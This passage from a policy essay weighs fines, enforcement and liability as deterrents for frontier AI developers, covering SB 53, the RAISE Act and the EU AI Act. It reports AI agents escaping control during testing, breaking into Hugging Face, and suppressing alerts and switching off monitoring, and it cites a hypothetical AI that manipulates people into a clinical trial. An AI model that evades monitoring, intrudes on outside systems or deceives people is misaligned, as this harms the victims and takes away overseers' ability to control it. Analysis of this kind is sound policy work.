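The same thing could happen with AI. Without a specific law, a developer that ignores warnings from its own staff faces uncertain consequences, including lawsuits, investigations and a hostile Congress. A statute that sets the price of a violation at $1 million could reassure it. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by making clear that the fine doesn't replace other consequences and that repeated violations will bring heavier ones.

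The evidence for the effect is mixed. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded the behaviour of individual families and found the effect again. Lateness increased most among families who had often been late before the fine. But in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described similar situations to people in a survey, who said fines would deter them and they would return to their earlier behaviour once the fines ended. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may not predict their own behaviour well.

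A French city that fined late parents also had a different result from Haifa's. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. The city also explained the fine by describing the trouble lateness caused staff. The comparison with Haifa suggests that people are less likely to treat a fine as a price if it grows with the violation and a harsher penalty can follow.

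Even the original study doesn't support the idea that fines in general are useless. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. Parents in Haifa were certain to be fined if they came late, so the problem was the size of the fine.

### Penalties that stop useful work

Penalties that are too large risk over-deterrence, where developers give up activities that would benefit society on balance. Suppose releasing a model would bring $3 billion in benefits, all captured by the developer, and $1 billion in expected harm. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the developer would still release the model under a $2 billion penalty for any harm caused. An $8 billion penalty would make the developer expect to pay $4 billion, so it would cancel a release with a net benefit to society of $2 billion.

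A large penalty is less likely to discourage useful work when the law punishes only those who break a clear standard. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, actors who meet the standard pay nothing, so the penalty for falling below it can exceed the harm without discouraging anyone who complies. This works less well for frontier AI, where the standards are new and often vague. A developer that can't tell whether its testing is adequate may delay a useful model for months, or stay out of a whole area of research, to avoid an $8 billion fine.

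A series of models by The Anh Han and co-authors shows how sanctions can help or hurt in a race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the basic version. Two teams compete for a large prize and earn smaller amounts along the way. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed v, but with probability d it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy has earned more.

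When the prize is large and the race short, the smaller earnings hardly matter. Take as one unit what each of two safe teams earns per round on average. At v = 1.5 and d = 60%, the payoffs are roughly as follows:

- Two safe teams earn 1 each.
- Two unsafe teams earn 0.6 each, because they finish sooner but usually lose everything.
- An unsafe team that faces a safe one earns 1.2, and the safe team earns nothing.

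Both teams would do better if both were safe, but each gains by being unsafe when the other is safe. Being unsafe is also better for a team that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. Repeating the calculation for other levels of danger, d, shows that safety is better for the pair when d exceeds 1 − 1/v, and that it spreads through the population without help when d exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, these cutoffs are 33% and 78%.

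| Chance of disaster | Better for the teams together | What spreads without sanctions | Effect of sanctions on unsafe teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | They can suppress useful innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development | They can make the teams better off |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | They change little |

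Sanctions are useful only in the middle range, though that range becomes wider when more teams compete.

The model gives another reason to doubt that small fines deter. In it, outsiders may discover a team's unsafe work, in which case the team loses its earnings for that round. This penalty doesn't change the cutoffs in a short race, because ordinary earnings are small compared with the prize. With the numbers Han and co-authors use, the two teams share 4 units of ordinary earnings per round, while the prize is worth an average of 100 units per round. In a much longer race, where ordinary earnings outweigh the prize, the chance of detection does affect what teams do.

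*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models sanctions that take away speed instead of money. A safe team can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it, but loses some of its own speed by doing so. This reduces unsafe development when the danger is in the middle range, especially if the sanction slows the rival much more than the team that imposes it. Such sanctions do the most harm when the danger is low, because they give the safe team so large an advantage that safe development spreads even though both teams would be better off moving fast.

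Rewards that speed up safe teams don't suppress useful innovation in this way, but in the middle range they usually reduce unsafe development less than sanctions do. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when there is early evidence of high risk.

Penalties that delay a developer have a practical advantage over fines, because the regulator doesn't need to know what a month's lead is worth. If a developer gains a month by breaking the law and has a 50% chance of being punished, an order keeping its model off the market for more than two months would outweigh the gain, provided each month is worth about the same. At a 10% chance, the order would have to last more than ten months. Unlike a fine, such an order would also hurt customers who rely on the model.

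The model's low-danger range is a poor guide to frontier AI because it counts only the developers' losses, which makes a 30% chance of disaster acceptable. Han and co-authors checked that the cutoffs stay the same in a short race if the competing teams share the loss. Harm to the public, however, lowers the cutoff above which safety is better for everyone together. If each disaster harms outsiders nine times as much as the team responsible, that cutoff falls from 33% to 3.3%. The teams' own incentives stay the same, so the range in which sanctions help grows from 33–78% to 3.3–78%. Sanctions could still over-deter, but only where the chance of disaster is below 3.3%.

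### Sanctions tied to a commitment

A government may not know which range a technology falls into until it is too late to regulate it easily. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a sanction that would work without this knowledge. Before the race, two teams can promise each other to develop safely, but the promise binds them only if both make it. If a team then breaks it, its rival or an outside institution sanctions that team. A team that openly refuses to promise can take risks without punishment.

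The agreement still serves its purpose in the middle range despite this freedom to refuse, because the teams that support it develop safely only with a partner who has also promised. A team that refuses can no longer exploit a safe rival. In the example with a 60% chance of disaster, a team that refuses faces an unsafe rival and earns 0.6, while two teams that keep their promises earn 1 each. Promising becomes the more successful strategy, and other teams copy it.

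When the danger is low, teams do better by refusing to promise. At a 10% chance of disaster, two unsafe teams earn about 1.35 each, while two teams bound by a promise earn 1 each. Most teams therefore stay out of the agreement and innovate quickly, which is also better for the teams as a group. The regulator doesn't have to estimate the danger, because the teams reveal what they know about it when they decide whether to promise.

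The sanction is still essential because without it, a team could promise to be safe, wait for its partner to slow down and take the whole prize. Some teams in the model do cheat like this when sanctions are inefficient. The result therefore doesn't support purely voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord.

Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause applied whatever its rivals did. Such a promise would probably be easier to keep if it took effect only once the other frontier developers had made it too, and if a court could then enforce it. California's law instead requires every large developer to have a framework, which binds that developer regardless of what competitors promise.

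The right to refuse to promise safety becomes a serious weakness once outsiders can be harmed. At a 10% chance of disaster, the teams would still choose to race because each can expect to earn 1.35 instead of 1. If the public also lost nine times as much as the team in every disaster, the expected harm would cancel the entire benefit of racing. The developers would have decided among themselves to run that risk, and a sanction that applies only to those who promised to be safe could not be applied to them.

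## Penalties and enforcement under the frontier AI laws in force

Since January 1, 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it or risk a fine, but each developer decides what to promise in its framework. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. The European Union goes further and requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the dangers those models pose.

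### What each law punishes

Under Senate Bill 53, whose full text is in AGORA, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
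- breaks its own framework.

All of these concern a failure to disclose, deception or a broken promise. Taking a large risk isn't in itself a violation. A developer could publish a lax framework, publicly acknowledge that its next model might help someone make a biological weapon, and release the model without breaking this law. The legislators wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but only in the bill's opening findings, which carry no penalty.

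The penalty also doesn't apply to some well-funded developers. It covers only those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers below that threshold still have to report incidents, but the clause sets no penalty for them if they don't. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and almost no sales could train a frontier model, conceal an accident and owe nothing under this clause.

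New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 has the same general design. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law | Main duties | What can bring a fine | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
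|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Silence, misleading statements, a broken framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Missing reports, false statements | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general |
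| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model; if it is among the most advanced, also reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | Any intentional or negligent breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The EU's AI Act is the only law in the table that punishes unsafe development itself. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission can therefore fine a company for doing too little about a danger, even if the company has fully disclosed it. Article 101 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, also allows fines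 for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

Penalties here are also light for young companies. The €15 million maximum applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with no sales risks no more than that, however much money it has raised.

The Commission has stronger measures than fines. Since August 2 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a provider to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Like the delays discussed in the previous section, a recall deters without anyone having to estimate what a month's lead is worth. But the developer loses only its European sales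 and can go on training the next model elsewhere.

### The larger penalties that lawmakers dropped

SB 53 replaced the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), which the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53. The April draft of SB 1047 would have created a state agency to receive incident reports and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check whether a customer meant to train a powerful model. Legislators later removed the agency. The version that Governor Newsom vetoed would have required independent audits and banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

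SB 1047 would have capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and at 30% for a repeated violation. Those penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or was an imminent threat to public safety. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, not to the fines.

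Amendments weakened New York's RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The bill as passed prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They also brought the act close to California's law, which spared developers from two conflicting sets of rules.

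The previous section assumed that a month's lead is worth $1.4 billion to a frontier developer, or just under $2 million an hour. Dividing each maximum penalty by that hourly rate gives the lead that is worth as much as the fine. A developer would still profit from a violation that gained it a longer lead, even if it were certain to be fined.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Lead of equal value |
|---|---|---|
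| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Half an hour |
| RAISE Act as amended, repeated violation | $3 million | An hour and a half |
| RAISE Act as first passed, repeated violation | $30 million | 15 hours |
| SB 1047, first violation, $500 million training run | $50 million | 26 hours |
| SB 1047, repeated violation, same training run | $150 million | 3 days |
| EU AI Act, $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | 32 days |

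Restoring SB 1047's fines would therefore do little to stop a developer from racing. A fine based on training costs also leaves out most of what developers spend, since only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The more effective deterrent in SB 1047 was its ban on unreasonably risky releases, which the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce by injunction.

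### The complaints against OpenAI in California

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

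The group's September complaint depends less on interpretation. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to satisfy the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It committed OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assigned no tiers to GPT-5.6's preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

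OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, a danger that OpenAI's own agents had just demonstrated.

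If each release counts as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million for the September allegations. If each missing tier counts separately, the maximum for the 12 violations is $12 million, about the value of a six-hour lead. Either sum might be enough to make a company fill in a missing rating, but not to force it to delay a release.

The dispute also gives developers a reason to promise less when they next revise their frameworks. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control, the September complaint would have had a much weaker basis.

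On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. (Unfair-competition law allows the state to sue over breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part.)

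Hundreds of agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. Bonta alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

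OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri objects that California's suit over the Hugging Face hack seems to single out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He says OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

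The suit gives some support to the view that existing law is enough. Bonta can use nuisance law to challenge the dangerous testing itself, which SB 53 does not forbid. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An order that slowed OpenAI's testing could be a stronger deterrent than any fine in SB 53.

His case also shows that this route is slow. He sued four months after the attack, and he says OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with blog posts and other public information, plus redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. An executive deciding whether to delay a launch will give little weight to a court order that may come years later or never.

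### Europe's first use of its powers

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began more quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

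The Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By November it was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

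A developer that ignores such a request, or answers it misleadingly, can be fined up to 3% of turnover for that alone. This is a large advantage over SB 53, which has no comparable penalty for refusing to answer an investigator's questions.

But it is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, was already on the market, but an attack by the unreleased research system alone would have been harder to bring under the Act.

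It is uncertain whether developers must report the same incidents. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be to qualify. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the Act required this report but may not require developers to report future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to report the attack.

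OpenAI did not formally report a later-discovered incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesman confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, adding that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. If lawyers can't agree on what a developer must report, the Commission will find it hard to prove that a failure to report was intentional or negligent, which it must do to impose a fine.

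The AI Office is also understaffed. According to an Agence Europe headline, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### How a violation comes to light

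The deterrence condition depends partly on the chance of discovery, which lawmakers can raise mainly through incident reports, whistleblower protection, and audits.

#### Incident reports

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
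- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so probably only the last kind could apply to it. The same is true of most of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI admitted to Bonta. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. That looks closer to the definition, but OpenAI is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

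A second weakness is that the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. A company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents to report, so a reporting duty without a monitoring duty gives it a slight reason not to monitor them well.

SB 53 does give the state one regular source of information on unreleased models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But the developer writes the summary, and the public can't request it. From 2027 the office will publish yearly figures on incidents without naming companies, so customers and investors won't be able to use the figures to tell which developer to avoid.

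#### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what their company hasn't reported, and SB 53 gives some of them strong protection against retaliation. An employee who sues only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused.

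That channel would have carried the two OpenAI employees' warnings about monitoring to the board as well as the executives, though perhaps not before the launch.

The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Poor monitoring may not meet that standard unless the company committed to better monitoring in its framework, so a vague framework weakens the protection. The protection covers disclosures to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to the press, through which the public learned of the warnings at OpenAI.

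In Europe, the AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers and another for companies that build on a provider's models. These companies may notice faults that the provider's own staff have reason to keep quiet about.

#### Audits

An auditor can find problems that no employee has noticed or dared to report. An earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits (Stanford Law School, 2025), but the enacted law does not. A large developer must describe its approach to outside assessment and say how far outsiders were involved with each new model, but it can comply by saying that they were not involved.

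The EU's power to evaluate models is stronger, provided the AI Office has people who can use it. In November, the office used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to seek expert advice on "embedded" evaluations. Embedded access matters because an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell how the company handled earlier models during testing. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

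An invented example shows how these measures combine. Suppose a developer breaks its framework by skipping a test. An incident report has a 10% chance of revealing this, a whistleblower 20% and an auditor 40%, each independently of the others. Once the attorney general knows, the chance of the full $1 million fine is 50%.

| Means of discovery | Chance of discovery | Chance of a fine | Expected fine |
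|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 10% | 5% | $50,000 |
| Incident reports and whistleblowers | 28% | 14% | $140,000 |
| Incident reports, whistleblowers and audits | 57% | 28% | $284,000 |

If the test costs $200,000, as in the previous section, only the conditions in the last row would deter the developer from skipping it. The audits that California's legislators left out could therefore have deterred small violations.

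### The case for modest penalties

Supporters of these laws don't expect them to stop a race. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Ziosi and colleagues, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. It argues that acting too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose their reasoning and leaves the state to check their claims. (Since working on the report, one co-author has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports.) Bailey also argues for starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

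This argument supports keeping the fines modest. If violating its framework could cost a developer $1 billion, its lawyers would remove specific commitments, and the public would learn less about how it handles risk. If the maximum fine is $1 million, a developer can risk making precise commitments, such as OpenAI's tiers, even if it occasionally falls short of them.

A similar argument supports leaving enforcement to the attorney general, who can ignore trivial lapses and concentrate on dangerous ones. If anyone could sue for $1 million per violation, a rival or a campaign group could turn 12 missing ratings into a $12 million claim, then search every document the developer published for more. That would be a nuisance for OpenAI, but a few hundred such claims could ruin a developer whose revenue had only just passed $500 million, even if none of the lapses had endangered anyone.

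A reckless developer can lose more than $1 million, because SB 53 expressly leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place. Developers are therefore less likely to treat the fine as the price of a violation, as parents in Haifa did when day-care centers fined them for late pickups. Bonta's suit shows that the other laws are a real threat.

These are good reasons not to impose huge fines for paperwork, but they depend on the state checking what companies claim. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs stronger outside evaluation and that the government must receive enough information about serious incidents. The low maximum fine makes checking less likely, because an attorney general with few lawyers has little reason to spend years fighting one of the world's richest companies over $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue, so the chance of punishment falls close to zero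 if that official is busy, cautious or hoping for the industry's support.

Lawmakers could address much of this without letting private parties sue. They could keep the $1 million maximum penalty for late or incomplete documents and set a far higher one for hiding an incident or misleading an investigator. A developer has no legitimate reason to do either, so a severe penalty would discourage little useful work.

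## Liability for harm and the limit of what a company can pay

A company that harms someone can already be sued, whether or not any statute mentions AI. Some people, including the Trump administration, therefore reject the idea that frontier developers have been working without legal deterrents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules.

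Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, partly agrees. He told a Senate hearing that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to deal with AI. But he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), so he evidently doesn't think existing law is strong enough.

### What a victim has to prove

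In a negligence suit, the victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that they suffered a loss.

Reasonable care is the main difficulty in AI cases. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts judge it narrowly. If a driver runs someone over in a large car, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests before releasing a model, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil thinks a developer that had done all the standard safety work would probably escape liability if a criminal got around the safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if the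 developer's engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is more hopeful. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), he accepts that negligence is harder to prove while norms for AI safety are still forming, but says negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

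Difficulty proving negligence weakens the deterrent in the same way a low chance of being fined does. If victims have only a 20% chance of convincing a court that leaving out a precaution was negligent, taking the precaution saves the developer, on average, only a fifth of the cost of the harm it prevents.

Product liability concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. The victim has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. A product can be defective because a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, or because the maker gave no adequate warning. The victim may first have to establish that an AI model is a product, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) says courts are unsure whether it is. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes one case, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer go ahead.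 Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, lists several activities that fall outside the usual scope of product liability, including a developer's internal use of its own models. That is a large gap, since the attacks of 2026 happened during testing.

The company also holds much of the evidence. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for the existing rules on causation, an attitude he calls "technological exceptionalism". Courts can sometimes infer fault without seeing inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. This works when everyone agrees on what a safe system would have done. It would be harder to infer fault because a terrorist got useful answers from a model that millions of people also use to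 study chemistry.

### An agent that enters a stranger's computer

An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's system during a test. If an OpenAI employee had broken in to cheat on an internal test, OpenAI would have been automatically liable, because employers are liable for what their staff do on the job. But *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* reports Weil's point that this rule doesn't apply to a model, which is neither a person nor an employee.

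Hugging Face could try suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, which allows suits by anyone who suffers a loss from a violation. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a provision that covers people who recklessly cause damage. They think a plaintiff could plausibly argue that it is reckless to switch off a model's safeguards, tell it to exploit software flaws and leave it a route to the internet. But the provision also requires that someone accessed the computer intentionally, and no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

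Negligence may be a better fit because it doesn't require intent. According to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, OpenAI deliberately disabled safety classifiers and ran models capable of attack in an environment that did not contain them, which looks like a failure to take reasonable care. Hugging Face would also have less trouble than most victims proving who was responsible, because OpenAI has said its models did it.

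Even a successful suit might not deter much, because ordinary damages only cover the victim's loss. If the attack cost Hugging Face $10 million (an invented figure), full compensation would cost OpenAI about as much as losing five hours of the lead valued in the earlier sections. Other victims may never sue because they don't know what happened. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure hadn't detected the intrusions themselves.

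### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI's users and their families have brought a different kind of case against the company. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance", according to Axios. Tech Policy Press reported in October that Florida had also sued in June, followed by eight more state attorneys general on October 14. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The eight states' suits are less than two months old, so they are far from a judgment.

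The families must show that a defect or a careless decision led to a particular person's death or illness. OpenAI can argue that the person had other troubles, but the families may have a record of every message the chatbot sent. The states' allegation is about what OpenAI told the public, so it depends less on tracing each injury to a particular conversation.

These suits are good evidence that developers face legal deterrents for some harms. The victims know they were harmed and which company made the product, and OpenAI can afford to pay them. If 12 suits each cost OpenAI $50 million, the total would be $600 million, or about the value of 13 days of lead. That is enough to justify a lot of work on how a chatbot talks to people in distress. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to do this work, since few parents will pay for a chatbot they think is dangerous.

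Catastrophic harm is different because the victims may be strangers to the company, the cause may be hard to trace, and the damages may exceed anything the company can pay. The suits therefore show that premise 4 is too strong if it means that developers face no legal pressure, but they provide little evidence about the worst risks.

### Harm that reasonable care does not prevent

Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. US courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and can do great harm even when people are careful. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. He thinks courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. Calo thinks that if courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to do so under current law, and legislators would have to change the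 rule.

Suppose a developer has run every test that experts consider standard, and its new model still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $50 million. Waiting two months for better safeguards would remove the risk and cost the developer $30 million.

- Under negligence, the developer has taken reasonable care and expects to pay nothing, so it releases the model now.
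- Under strict liability, it expects to pay $50 million, so it waits.

Strict liability gives developers a reason to invent precautions that no court would yet demand, and to ask whether a release is worthwhile at all. It raises *s*, the developer's share of the harm in the first section's formula, towards 1. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe fell by more than half when each lab had to count all the danger from its own research.

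Strict liability may also help companies learn about their own risks. In a negligence case, an email from a worried employee is evidence against the company, so managers have a reason to discourage such emails. A strictly liable company owes compensation whether or not employees raised concerns, and it gains by learning about a fault early enough to fix it.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would hold back useful AI. Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to cover the expected damages through higher prices. This holds only for benefits the developer can charge for. Suppose a model would bring $3 billion in benefits and $1.5 billion in expected harm, but the developer could collect only $1 billion from customers because the rest of the benefits would go to people who never buy the product, such as patients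 helped by published research. The developer would cancel the release, even though it would bring society a net benefit of $1.5 billion. Subsidies could correct this, but someone would have to work out which models should receive them.

### Why large harms escape liability

Neither rule works fully when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. They have too little reason to be careful because other people bear any loss beyond the injurer's assets.

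If a developer is worth $1 trillion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so it expects to pay only $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $11 billion to remove the risk, even though removing it would be worth $100 billion to society. It would also have no financial reason to reduce the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, because it would lose everything either way.

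Shavell found that a negligence rule can sometimes deter a judgment-proof company better than strict liability does. Suppose a precaution costs $7 billion and halves the chance of the same disaster, from 1% to 0.5%.

| Rule | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Does the company spend $7 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | No |
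| Negligence, if courts require the precaution | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion | Yes |

A company that meets the negligence standard owes nothing, so it saves its whole expected payment rather than just part of it. This incentive depends on courts knowing which precautions to require, and for frontier AI they mostly don't. Still, the incentive is a reason for legislators to combine strict liability with clear safety standards.

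A valuation of $1 trillion also overstates what victims could collect, because it depends on future profits that investors might stop expecting long before the first trial. If a disaster would bankrupt the company even without lawsuits, liability gives it no further reason to prevent one. Damages therefore deter most when the harm falls mainly on other people and the developer can still pay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

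Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He expects that some dangerous AI systems will first cause smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The harm is small enough to compensate, but it shows that the system would deceive people against its users' wishes. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, to charge the developer for the uninsurable risk it took.

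The size of the award depends on how often near misses occur. If there are *k* of them for every catastrophe and the catastrophe would cost *H*, then each near miss should bring punitive damages of *H*/*k*. (This leaves out whatever the company would pay after the catastrophe itself.)

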